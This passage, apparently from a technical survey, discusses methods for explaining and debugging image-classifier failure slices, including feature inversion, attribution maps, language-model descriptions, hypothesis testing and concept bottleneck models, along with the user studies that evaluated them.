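They then trained a network and checked what it had learned by changing one attribute at a time. The prediction changed in 41.7% of cases when the legs were moved, 7.1% when the colour was changed, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Changes to colour and, to a lesser extent, shape shifted the score in a consistent direction, but changes to the background did not. The correct answers were therefore that the network uses legs, colour and shape, but not background or posture.

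One of the explanations was a set of *counterfactuals*, altered versions of a picture that show what would change the network's answer. The network was invertible, like the one Jacobsen and colleagues built, so every feature vector belonged to exactly one image. If z is a picture's feature vector, w the weights that produce the class score, φ the network up to z and α the size of the step, the altered picture is

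$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The score changes by α times the squared length of w. The method is feature inversion of a shifted target, with an exact solution and no image prior. Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually from a shape the model confidently classified as Peeky to one it confidently classified as Stretchy.

The much simpler baseline displayed 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's confidence in each class. A third display used real pictures, with the relevant regions highlighted, to show concepts found by factorising the network's feature vectors.

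The study began with 240 participants and kept 192 after quality checks. Each saw one kind of display and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the counterfactuals, 84.5% of answers were correct, against 80.8% with the baseline, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.441). The similar averages conceal larger differences between attributes:

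| Attribute | Does the network use it? | Baseline, % correct | Counterfactuals, % correct | Effect of the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 86 | 100 | Helped |
| Colour | Yes | 59 | 82 | Helped |
| Block shape | Yes | 93 | 90 | No clear difference |
| Posture | No | 70 | 71 | No clear difference |
| Background | No | 96 | 79 | Misled |

The colour result is the best evidence that an inverted image can reveal a spurious feature that people miss in ordinary pictures. Many participants in the baseline looked for a strict rule, so if they saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, they concluded that colour didn't matter. The counterfactuals showed the same animal changing colour as its score changed, which made a tendency easier to see.

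The inversions also changed the background slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure these changes and found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the background shifted by 0.045 on average and colour by 0.440. In their written answers, 21 participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them decided it was relevant. An exact inversion can therefore mislead people about which visible changes matter.

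The researchers planned the overall comparison in advance but not the comparisons for each attribute, though they corrected those for multiple testing. The pictures were far simpler than photographs. The counterfactuals also had two advantages over an inversion of a failure slice, because each came from a single picture instead of an average and people could compare it with its neighbours.

### Explanations that lowered accuracy

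The concept display did much worse than the baseline, with 32% of answers correct. It misled people about every attribute, and 81% of participants judged the background relevant although the network did not use it. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but colour, shape and legs overlap in the picture, so a highlighted region could stand for any of them. The display used real pictures, so its failure is weak evidence about synthesised images of concepts, but it shows that people may do worse with an explanation than by guessing at random.

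Attribution maps can also lower accuracy. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowd workers a photograph that an ImageNet classifier had got wrong, told them the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five attribution maps from three methods. These workers guessed the label less often than the others, although they should have guessed it more often if the maps explained the mistake.

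In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without them. The two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both, so the researchers ran a stricter version in which separate groups of workers saw the same 200 new photographs. Accuracy was again lower with the maps, at 63% compared with 73% without them (p < 0.01). The table shows the results of the second experiment, with the errors sorted by their likely cause, as judged by the researchers.

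| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps, % correct | With maps, % correct | Effect of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52 | 57 | No clear difference |
| It named another object in the photograph | 20 | 71 | 74 | No clear difference |
| It confused things that look alike | 112 | 84 | 66 | Misled |
| It relied on the setting | 18 | 59 | 41 | Misled |
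| The dataset's label was wrong | 6 | 77 | 67 | No clear difference |

The fourth row matters most for debugging because these errors come from spurious features. For instance, the classifier predicted "shower curtain" for a bathroom that had none. The row contains only 18 photographs, but accuracy for this kind of error also fell in the first experiment, from 75% to 54%.

Workers could do well without the maps because the classifier's wrong label often suited the photograph better than the other options, which were random ImageNet classes. A person may choose correctly just by asking what the photograph resembles, and a map of highlighted patches could distract them from that. Shen and Huang suggest other reasons, including that the maps may represent the classifier's mistakes poorly. Casper and colleagues found signs of such a weakness when they tested 16 attribution methods on photographs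 containing a planted patch. Only one method, which covers parts of the photograph in turn, consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector.

Synthesised images also misled people, although the averages for the planted faults don't show this. Of the 108 combinations of nine methods and 12 faults, there were 24 in which at least half of the participants chose the right trigger and 26 in which at most 5% did, which is less than half the rate of guessing. With the retrained image generator, 100% of people identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork, while 98% identified the fork with the version that had adjusted internal values. An engineer using the retrained generator to look for the fork would have had no warning that it would fail.

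Scores may have been low because the images resembled a wrong option, or because they showed nothing useful and people chose the same wrong option for another reason. A "can't tell" option would have helped to distinguish misleading images from uninformative ones.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies showed people inverted images of a failure slice and checked their hypotheses against a known fault. The Barlow and AttributionScanner studies collected hypotheses and opinions without checking them, and the single-unit experiments tested whether people could predict a unit's response. It is therefore unknown whether inverted images help engineers diagnose a slice, but a fairly ordinary experiment could address this.

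The experiment should ask whether inversions add anything to photographs that the engineer already has. Researchers could assign participants at random to four conditions, each with 30 pictures:

1. 30 misclassified photographs from the slice
2. 20 of those photographs and 10 inversions of the slice
3. 20 of those photographs and 10 sham inversions, made in the same way from random groups of correctly classified photographs of the same class
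4. 30 inversions of the slice and no photographs

If people do better in the second condition than in the first, inversions help more than extra photographs do. The third condition tests whether any benefit comes from the content of the inversions, since unusual pictures might make people look harder. The fourth measures what people can learn from the inversions alone. If people do well in the fourth condition but no better in the second than in the first, the inversions repeat information already in the photographs.

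Researchers should plant the faults and make some of them hard to identify from photographs. For instance, they could train a model to associate fences, but not snow, with the wrong class. Snow would appear equally often with every class in the training data. Every photograph in the slice would then show dogs with both a fence and snow. In a second model, fences and snow would swap roles, so that people who tend to notice fences gain no advantage overall. Before showing anyone the slices, the researchers would edit the fence or the snow out of some photographs and confirm that the error rate changes only when they remove the one linked to the wrong class in training.

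Such slices test the main claim for inversion, that it shows what the network responds to and not just what the photographs share. Inversion may fail this test, because a feature vector can encode snow even if the model doesn't use it to make its prediction. Other slices should have a single obvious property, a missing property such as the chest drain, or a visual style. No method in Casper and colleagues' first study reliably revealed visual styles. A few groups should consist of random errors with no shared cause, to measure how often people report a fault that isn't there. The planted associations should vary in strength, since very strong ones would make the task too easy.

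The researchers would fix the encoder, layer, target, prior and number of runs beforehand, and show the resulting images without choosing the best by eye. They would also report how often the failing model makes the original error on the inversions.

The main outcome would be each participant's written hypothesis about the fault, with "can't tell" and "no common cause" also allowed. Judges who don't know which condition the participant was in would decide whether the hypothesis names the planted fault. The researchers would also measure the model's accuracy on new photographs that fit the hypothesis, as in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, because a participant might find a real fault that nobody planted. They would use the share of correct hypotheses to judge whether the inversions helped, and the share of wrong ones to judge whether they misled. Both shares could rise if the inversions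 made people less willing to answer "can't tell". Participants should also rate their confidence, since a confident wrong hypothesis is the most likely to lead to a repair that wastes effort.

The experiment would need about 170 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% correct at the usual 5% significance level. If each person examined one slice, that would take 680 people in total, fewer than the 1,000 who took part in the first study of planted faults. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on their two studies and pilots, and estimated that comparing one new explanation with their baseline would cost about £1,400.

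## Checking a reading and choosing between kinds of explanation

Until someone runs that experiment, engineers have to check each reading of an inverted image for themselves. They can state the reading in words as a hypothesis about the model's errors, collect photographs that fit it, and count the model's mistakes on them. Once the hypothesis is in words, this check doesn't depend on the inverted image, so it also works for hypotheses that come from exemplars, heat maps or a language model.

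### From a reading to a tested claim

The engineer should first set aside details that change from run to run, and inversions on which the model no longer makes the error. The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. Write the error hypothesis before looking at the exemplars. Name the class, the property and the size of the effect, for example "the model gets dogs in snow wrong more often than other dogs, by at least ten percentage points". Also define the property, such as whether a few white patches on grass count as snow.
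2. Ask a second person to read the same images without knowing the first reading or seeing the slice. If the two readings differ, test both.
3. Collect photographs of the same class that fit the hypothesis and photographs that don't, from data that played no part in finding the slice. Whoever sorts them shouldn't see the model's predictions, because it is easier to notice snow in a photograph that is known to be a mistake.
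4. Run the model on both groups and compare the error rates.
5. Where possible, edit the property into some photographs and out of others, and see whether the predictions change.

The engineer who found the slice has usually seen its photographs already, so a colleague should do the first reading too.

The simplest way to get fresh data is to set aside some of the labelled photographs before running slice discovery. If the property is rare, these may include too few examples of it. In that case, the engineer can search a larger collection with CLIP and check the results by eye, as *Where Does My Model Underperform?* did. This search probably favours obvious cases, such as deep snow, so the finding may not hold for a light dusting.

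### An invented example

In this invented example, an engineer inverts the average feature vector of a slice of misclassified dog photographs and reads the resulting image as "snow". A colleague who hasn't seen the slice reads it as "wire fence". They write down both hypotheses, collect held-out photographs of dogs, and count the model's errors on them.

| Hypothesis | Errors where it fits | Errors where it doesn't | Difference | 95% interval |
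|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 36 of 200 (18%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 3 points | −4 to 10 |
| Wire fence | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 25 points | 12 to 38 |

If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of photographs, the interval is approximately

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The interval for snow includes zero, so the test doesn't support that reading. If snow made no difference, a gap of at least three points in either direction would still occur about 42% of the time. The interval also extends to about ten points, so the test doesn't prove that snow is harmless. The engineer would need about 2,400 photographs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15% versus 18%, and about 250 in each for 15% versus 25%.

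Suppose that 80% of the photographs in the slice show snow. Whether this is strong evidence depends on how common snow is among all the photographs of dogs. If 77% of them show snow, then an error rate of 18% on snowy photographs and 15% on the others is enough for 80% of the errors to show snow. A slice discovery method can also produce a snowy slice just by grouping the snowy errors together, as with the giraffes beside zebras.

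The result for the fence is much stronger, but it shows only that fences are correlated with errors. Dogs behind fences may also be further from the camera, or live in shelters with unusual lighting. To test whether the fence itself causes the errors, the engineer paints it out of the 24 misclassified photographs, and the model gets 13 of them right. Because the model may respond to traces left by editing, the engineer also repaints an equally large area of background in the same photographs as a control, and the model gets 3 right. Adding fences to correctly classified photographs would test whether fences introduce errors.

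A false hypothesis has about a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that lies entirely above zero, so an engineer who tests ten false hypotheses has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Engineers who test several hypotheses should therefore use new photographs to retest any that succeed.

### Why the slice's own data exaggerate the effect

A slice discovery method looks for groups with many errors, and some groups have many errors by chance. Suppose a model gets 15% of all photographs wrong, whatever they show, and a search examines 100 separate groups of 40 photographs. The average group will contain six errors, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will contain twelve or more, an error rate of at least 30%. If that group happens to consist of dogs in snow, the engineer will see a failure slice, but the error rate on new photographs of dogs in snow will be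 about 15%.

The bias is larger still if the slice contains only errors. The error rate is then 100% among both its snowy and its snowless photographs. The engineer also needs the photographs that the model got right, and has to look for snow in those just as thoroughly.

A check for snow in *VISLIX* illustrates the problem. The tool is for object detectors, and users test a hypothesis by typing a description. One expert noticed snow in some images, searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. On this group, the detector's precision (the share of detections that were really cars) was 0.38 and its recall (the share of real cars that it found) was 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 over the whole validation set. The expert concluded that the detector can perform worse when cars are covered by snow or branches,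 or when visibility is poor.

The figures for the snow group imply that it contained only three correct detections. The tool searched for snow in written explanations, which it generates only for errors. It then added a correct detection only if the detection's feature vector was close to that of one of the errors. The search would therefore have left out correctly detected snowy cars that looked different from those 13 errors. If the validation set contained 37 such cars, the detector's recall on snowy cars would be 83%, which is better than average. The expert's hypothesis may well be right, but this search could have appeared to support it even if it were wrong. The *VISLIX* paper proposes searching beyond the validation set in future, which would help if the search treated errors and correct detections alike.

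### How practitioners look for faults

Practitioners often skip this kind of check. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would investigate a faulty image classifier. With few or no explanations to work from, most formed a hypothesis and did not validate it.

The researchers then built a working tool and gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour each with a classifier of ten bird species. The classifier had planted faults. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no others did. The tool offered attribution maps, written descriptions of what the maps highlighted, summaries of these descriptions for each class, expert notes on the birds, and a search function, but no synthesised images.

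Participants received one point for identifying a fault and a suitable remedy, and half a point for the fault alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and the best reached seven. They also validated their hypotheses more than the interviewees had, which Balayn and colleagues attribute to the variety of explanations. The two groups are hard to compare, though, because the interviewees discussed a hypothetical model and the later participants could examine a real one. Every participant had the full tool, so the study can't show how much any one explanation contributed.

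Participants made mistakes similar to those people might make with inversions. Some formed a hypothesis from very few images and proposed a remedy without checking further. One decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species and then found confirmation in images of other birds. Unless the researchers prompted them, participants also tended to miss cases where the model was right for the wrong reason, such as recognising a merganser by the water. An engineer who inverts only failure slices would also miss these cases.

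All but one participant preferred visual explanations to text because the visuals could be taken in at a glance. But few participants knew much about birds, and the text helped them identify what a map had highlighted. Similarly, an engineer who isn't a radiologist may need a specialist to interpret an X-ray image synthesised by feature inversion. The search function was useful for testing hypotheses, but only half of the participants used it.

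Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners with at least three years in the field how they would decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Their methods varied widely and often depended on other people in the organisation. They overlooked some kinds of failure, and most didn't know the research on debugging models. An engineer who reports a finding from an inversion should therefore expect to explain the technique, but colleagues can judge a pair of error rates without knowing where the hypothesis came from.

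### Descriptions in words

A language model can describe a slice so that the engineer doesn't have to. For each error, *VISLIX* crops the detected object and its surroundings and uses a vision-language model to answer standard questions, such as what the object is and whether anything blocks the view. GPT-3.5 is given the answers, generates up to ten further questions, and then writes an explanation of the error. To describe a whole slice, the tool discards the explanations that differ most from the rest and uses GPT-3.5 to summarise the others.

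Six engineers and researchers who worked on driver assistance, none of them co-authors, tried the tool. Each used it on two detectors and rated its explanations for two others. Between them, the detectors covered cars, people, dogs and chairs. The experts agreed that the explanation was correct in 65% of ratings, were neutral in 21% and disagreed in 14%. No one checked the explanations on new images, so the ratings only show how plausible the experts found them. Two experts found that the explanations could be superficial and miss the specific reason for a failure.

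The tool made up some explanations. For one slice, it reported that the detector had mistaken towels, pillows or furniture for part of a dog. The researchers thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of the dog, or that a towel or pillow was covering it. Most of the explanations for individual errors were sound, and the mistake seems to have arisen when the tool summarised them. The tool also misinterpreted very small detections. Users have to notice a mistake before they can edit the explanation or have the tool write a new one.

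Words have a practical advantage over an inverted image, because an engineer can use them to search for more photographs. The researchers used descriptions of eight slices on which the person detector did badly to find similar training images. One more round of training on these images raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.754 to 0.785. Another round on the original training set lowered it to 0.727. However, an engineer can sometimes improve a detector's performance on a slice without explaining the slice. The researchers also selected training images by their closeness to each slice's average feature vector, without using any words, and reached 0.788.

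### Hypotheses that come with a test

A more recent approach has a language model propose hypotheses and then tests each one automatically. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *SliceLens* and now call it GH-ESD. Some hypotheses, such as "bicycle at night", come from the language model's general knowledge of what makes a task hard. Others, such as "bicycle obscured by a person", come from captions of particular regions in a sample of the images.

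To test a hypothesis, the method shows a vision-language model one region of an image at a time and asks whether the region matches the description. If z is the score that the model gives to each possible answer, the match is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

For example, scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a match of 0.88. The method keeps the hypothesis if the error rate rises as the match improves. In the published examples, "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend, and "cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples. The detector made fewer errors on the bicycles that best matched "bicycle at night", so the method rejected a hypothesis that most engineers would find plausible.

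This comes close to steps 3 and 4 of the procedure above, because the method compares regions that fit the hypothesis with regions that don't. But it generates some hypotheses from the same data it tests them on, and in its original form it searches many ranges of match scores for the steepest rise, which makes a chance finding more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that corrects for multiple hypotheses and found that the results remained stable. An engineer should still repeat the final comparison on new images.

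For the evaluation, experts defined failure slices in the output of real detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours checking which examples belonged to each. On average, 73% of the ten examples that GH-ESD ranked highest for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best competing method, HiBug2. The first release had reported a much larger advantage, 73% against 31%, because its comparison didn't include HiBug2's result.

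The benchmark is in one respect easier than an ordinary dataset, because the researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every example outside the defined slices. This removed the scattered errors with no common cause, which can lead people to false hypotheses. The scores measure agreement with the experts' slices, not whether reading the hypotheses helps engineers make better decisions.

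Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached 62%, while those from the image captions reached only 21%. A good first step may therefore be to list familiar difficulties before looking at the errors. Inversion is more likely to be useful for failures that wouldn't be on that list.

### Concepts on the model's own decision path

Neither of these text-based methods examines the failing model's internals. CB-SLICE does, but it requires a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. An engineer can switch a concept on or off and see how the class prediction changes.

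Konforti and colleagues use this to find the concepts behind a model's errors. If ĉ is the probability that the model gives to a concept, ŷ its class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ the class probabilities after switching the concept off and on, the concept's score for one image is

$$T = (1-\hat{c})\,D(\hat{y}_0 \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}\,D(\hat{y}_1 \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

where D measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other. The method averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. It then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

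The score can miss a concept that the model wrongly detects with high confidence. Suppose switching off a wrongly detected concept would change the class probabilities by 0.5 on this measure. The change adds 0.2 to the score if the model is 60% sure that the concept is present, but only 0.005 if it is 99% sure. Averaging across images makes a miss less likely if the model is unsure about the concept in other images.

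An example from Waterbirds, a dataset known for its misleading backgrounds, shows what the decision path can add. The concept model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain its errors, although an engineer who saw water in an inversion of misclassified landbirds would probably blame it. In one slice of these errors, CB-SLICE found that the model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so the wrong size pushed the model towards the wrong class. In other slices, including one of blond men with small noses, the model predicted every key concept correctly and still chose the wrong class, which suggests that it had seen too few examples of the combination.

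Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known failure slices, training the model in two ways on each. In seven of the eight cases, CB-SLICE had the highest share of images that belonged to the slice among the ten it ranked first. In the eighth, it scored 0.82 and a competing method scored 0.83. These results show that it finds slices well, but the evidence that its explanations are better consists of examples, such as a slice of women's portraits that Domino described with the word "man".

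CB-SLICE depends on concept labels that cover the cause of the failure. If nobody has labelled fences, it can't identify a fence as the cause. If the deployed model is an ordinary network, the engineer has to train a concept bottleneck model as well, and the two models may fail for different reasons. The explanation also identifies only the mistaken concept, "medium size", and not what in the photograph led the model to predict it, which might be the lake.

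The table compares these explanations with exemplars, attribution maps and inversion.

| Explanation | What it needs | What it can answer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | Photographs that people may look at | What the images share | Correct hypotheses 73% of the time with Domino's slices, 35% with random errors |
| Attribution maps | The photographs and usually the model's internal layers | Where in the image the prediction came from | Lower accuracy with maps than without in one controlled study |
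| Descriptions by a language model, as in *VISLIX* | Photographs and outside models | What the images share, in searchable words | Six experts, 65% agreement |
| Tested hypotheses, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues | Photographs, labels, predictions and outside models | Which describable conditions go with errors | 73% of top-ranked examples correct, 63% for the best competitor |
| Concepts on the decision path, as in the method of Konforti and colleagues | A concept bottleneck model and concept labels | Which named concepts led to the wrong class | Best or nearly best at recovering known slices on four datasets |
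| Feature inversion | Feature vectors and usually the encoder's weights | What the encoder registers in the images | Expert opinions, no controlled test on failure slices |

For most failure slices, exemplars are the best place to start because they take no effort to produce and people do fairly well with them. Inversion is easier to justify when nobody is allowed to look at the photographs, or when the aim is to learn what the network detects in them.

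### When nobody may look at the photographs

A hospital may be unable to share its X-rays with the company that built the classifier, and a phone maker may have promised that users' photographs never leave their phones. In either case, developers can't look at exemplars. Attribution maps are also unavailable, because people usually view them on top of the original image.

Synthetic images can help when researchers can't look at the real ones. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues (2019) simulated an app that classifies handwritten characters on users' devices, with a fault that reversed light and dark in some users' images. They trained one image generator on data from users for whom the classifier did well and another on data from those for whom it did badly. Comparing the two sets of generated images revealed the reversal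 without anyone looking at a real image. They trained the generators with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

This is good evidence for debugging with synthetic images but only indirect evidence for inversion. The generators learned from the images themselves, so they showed what the images had in common rather than what the classifier detected in them. The fault also affected the whole picture, which made it easier to see than a small object in a varied scene.

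Inversion needs less from the data holder, who could calculate the average feature vector of a slice and send only that. But an inverted image can still reveal private information, even though it is synthetic. Inversions of early layers are near-copies of the original photograph, and even inversions of late layers can reveal its colours and rough layout. Averaging the features of many photographs at a late layer hides more, especially if no person contributes several of them, but it lacks the guarantee of differential privacy. The data holder should therefore treat both the vector and the image as potentially sensitive.

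The engineer can still test a hypothesis without seeing the X-rays. Someone at the hospital can sort held-out X-rays by whether they show the suspected property, run the model on them, and return four numbers: the size of each group and the number of errors in it.

### When the question is what the network registers

Inverting the failing model's own feature vectors can provide evidence of what that model detects, which exemplars and outside language models can't show. Nobody needs to have named or labelled the property beforehand, so an inversion could suggest a texture, a border or a scanning pattern that a language model's explanation would be unlikely to include.

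The features used to group photographs can affect which failures are found. *VISLIX* compares its tool with AttributionScanner, the tool that displays inverted images, on 1,199 photographs from Waterbirds. AttributionScanner groups photographs by the failing classifier's own features, and VISLIX by those of a separate encoder. AttributionScanner found seven slices with accuracy below 70%, six of which involved water backgrounds. VISLIX found five, including gadwalls and mallards that the classifier took for landbirds, and towhees that the dataset had mislabelled as waterbirds. The two sets hardly overlapped. The tools also differ in other ways, and the comparison concerned their slices, not the inverted images. Still, it suggests that the failing model's own features are particularly useful for finding backgrounds that the model relies on.

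Inversion could also continue the analysis where CB-SLICE stops. An engineer who knows that a model wrongly predicts "medium size" for certain landbirds could invert the features the model uses to compute that concept and look for a lake in the synthesised images. The engineer could then edit the lake out of the photographs to test whether the concept prediction depends on it.

Sometimes an inversion shows a recurring pattern that nobody can name. The same procedure still works if a colleague can sort new photographs by whether they contain the pattern. If two colleagues can't agree on which photographs contain it, the pattern isn't yet clear enough to test.
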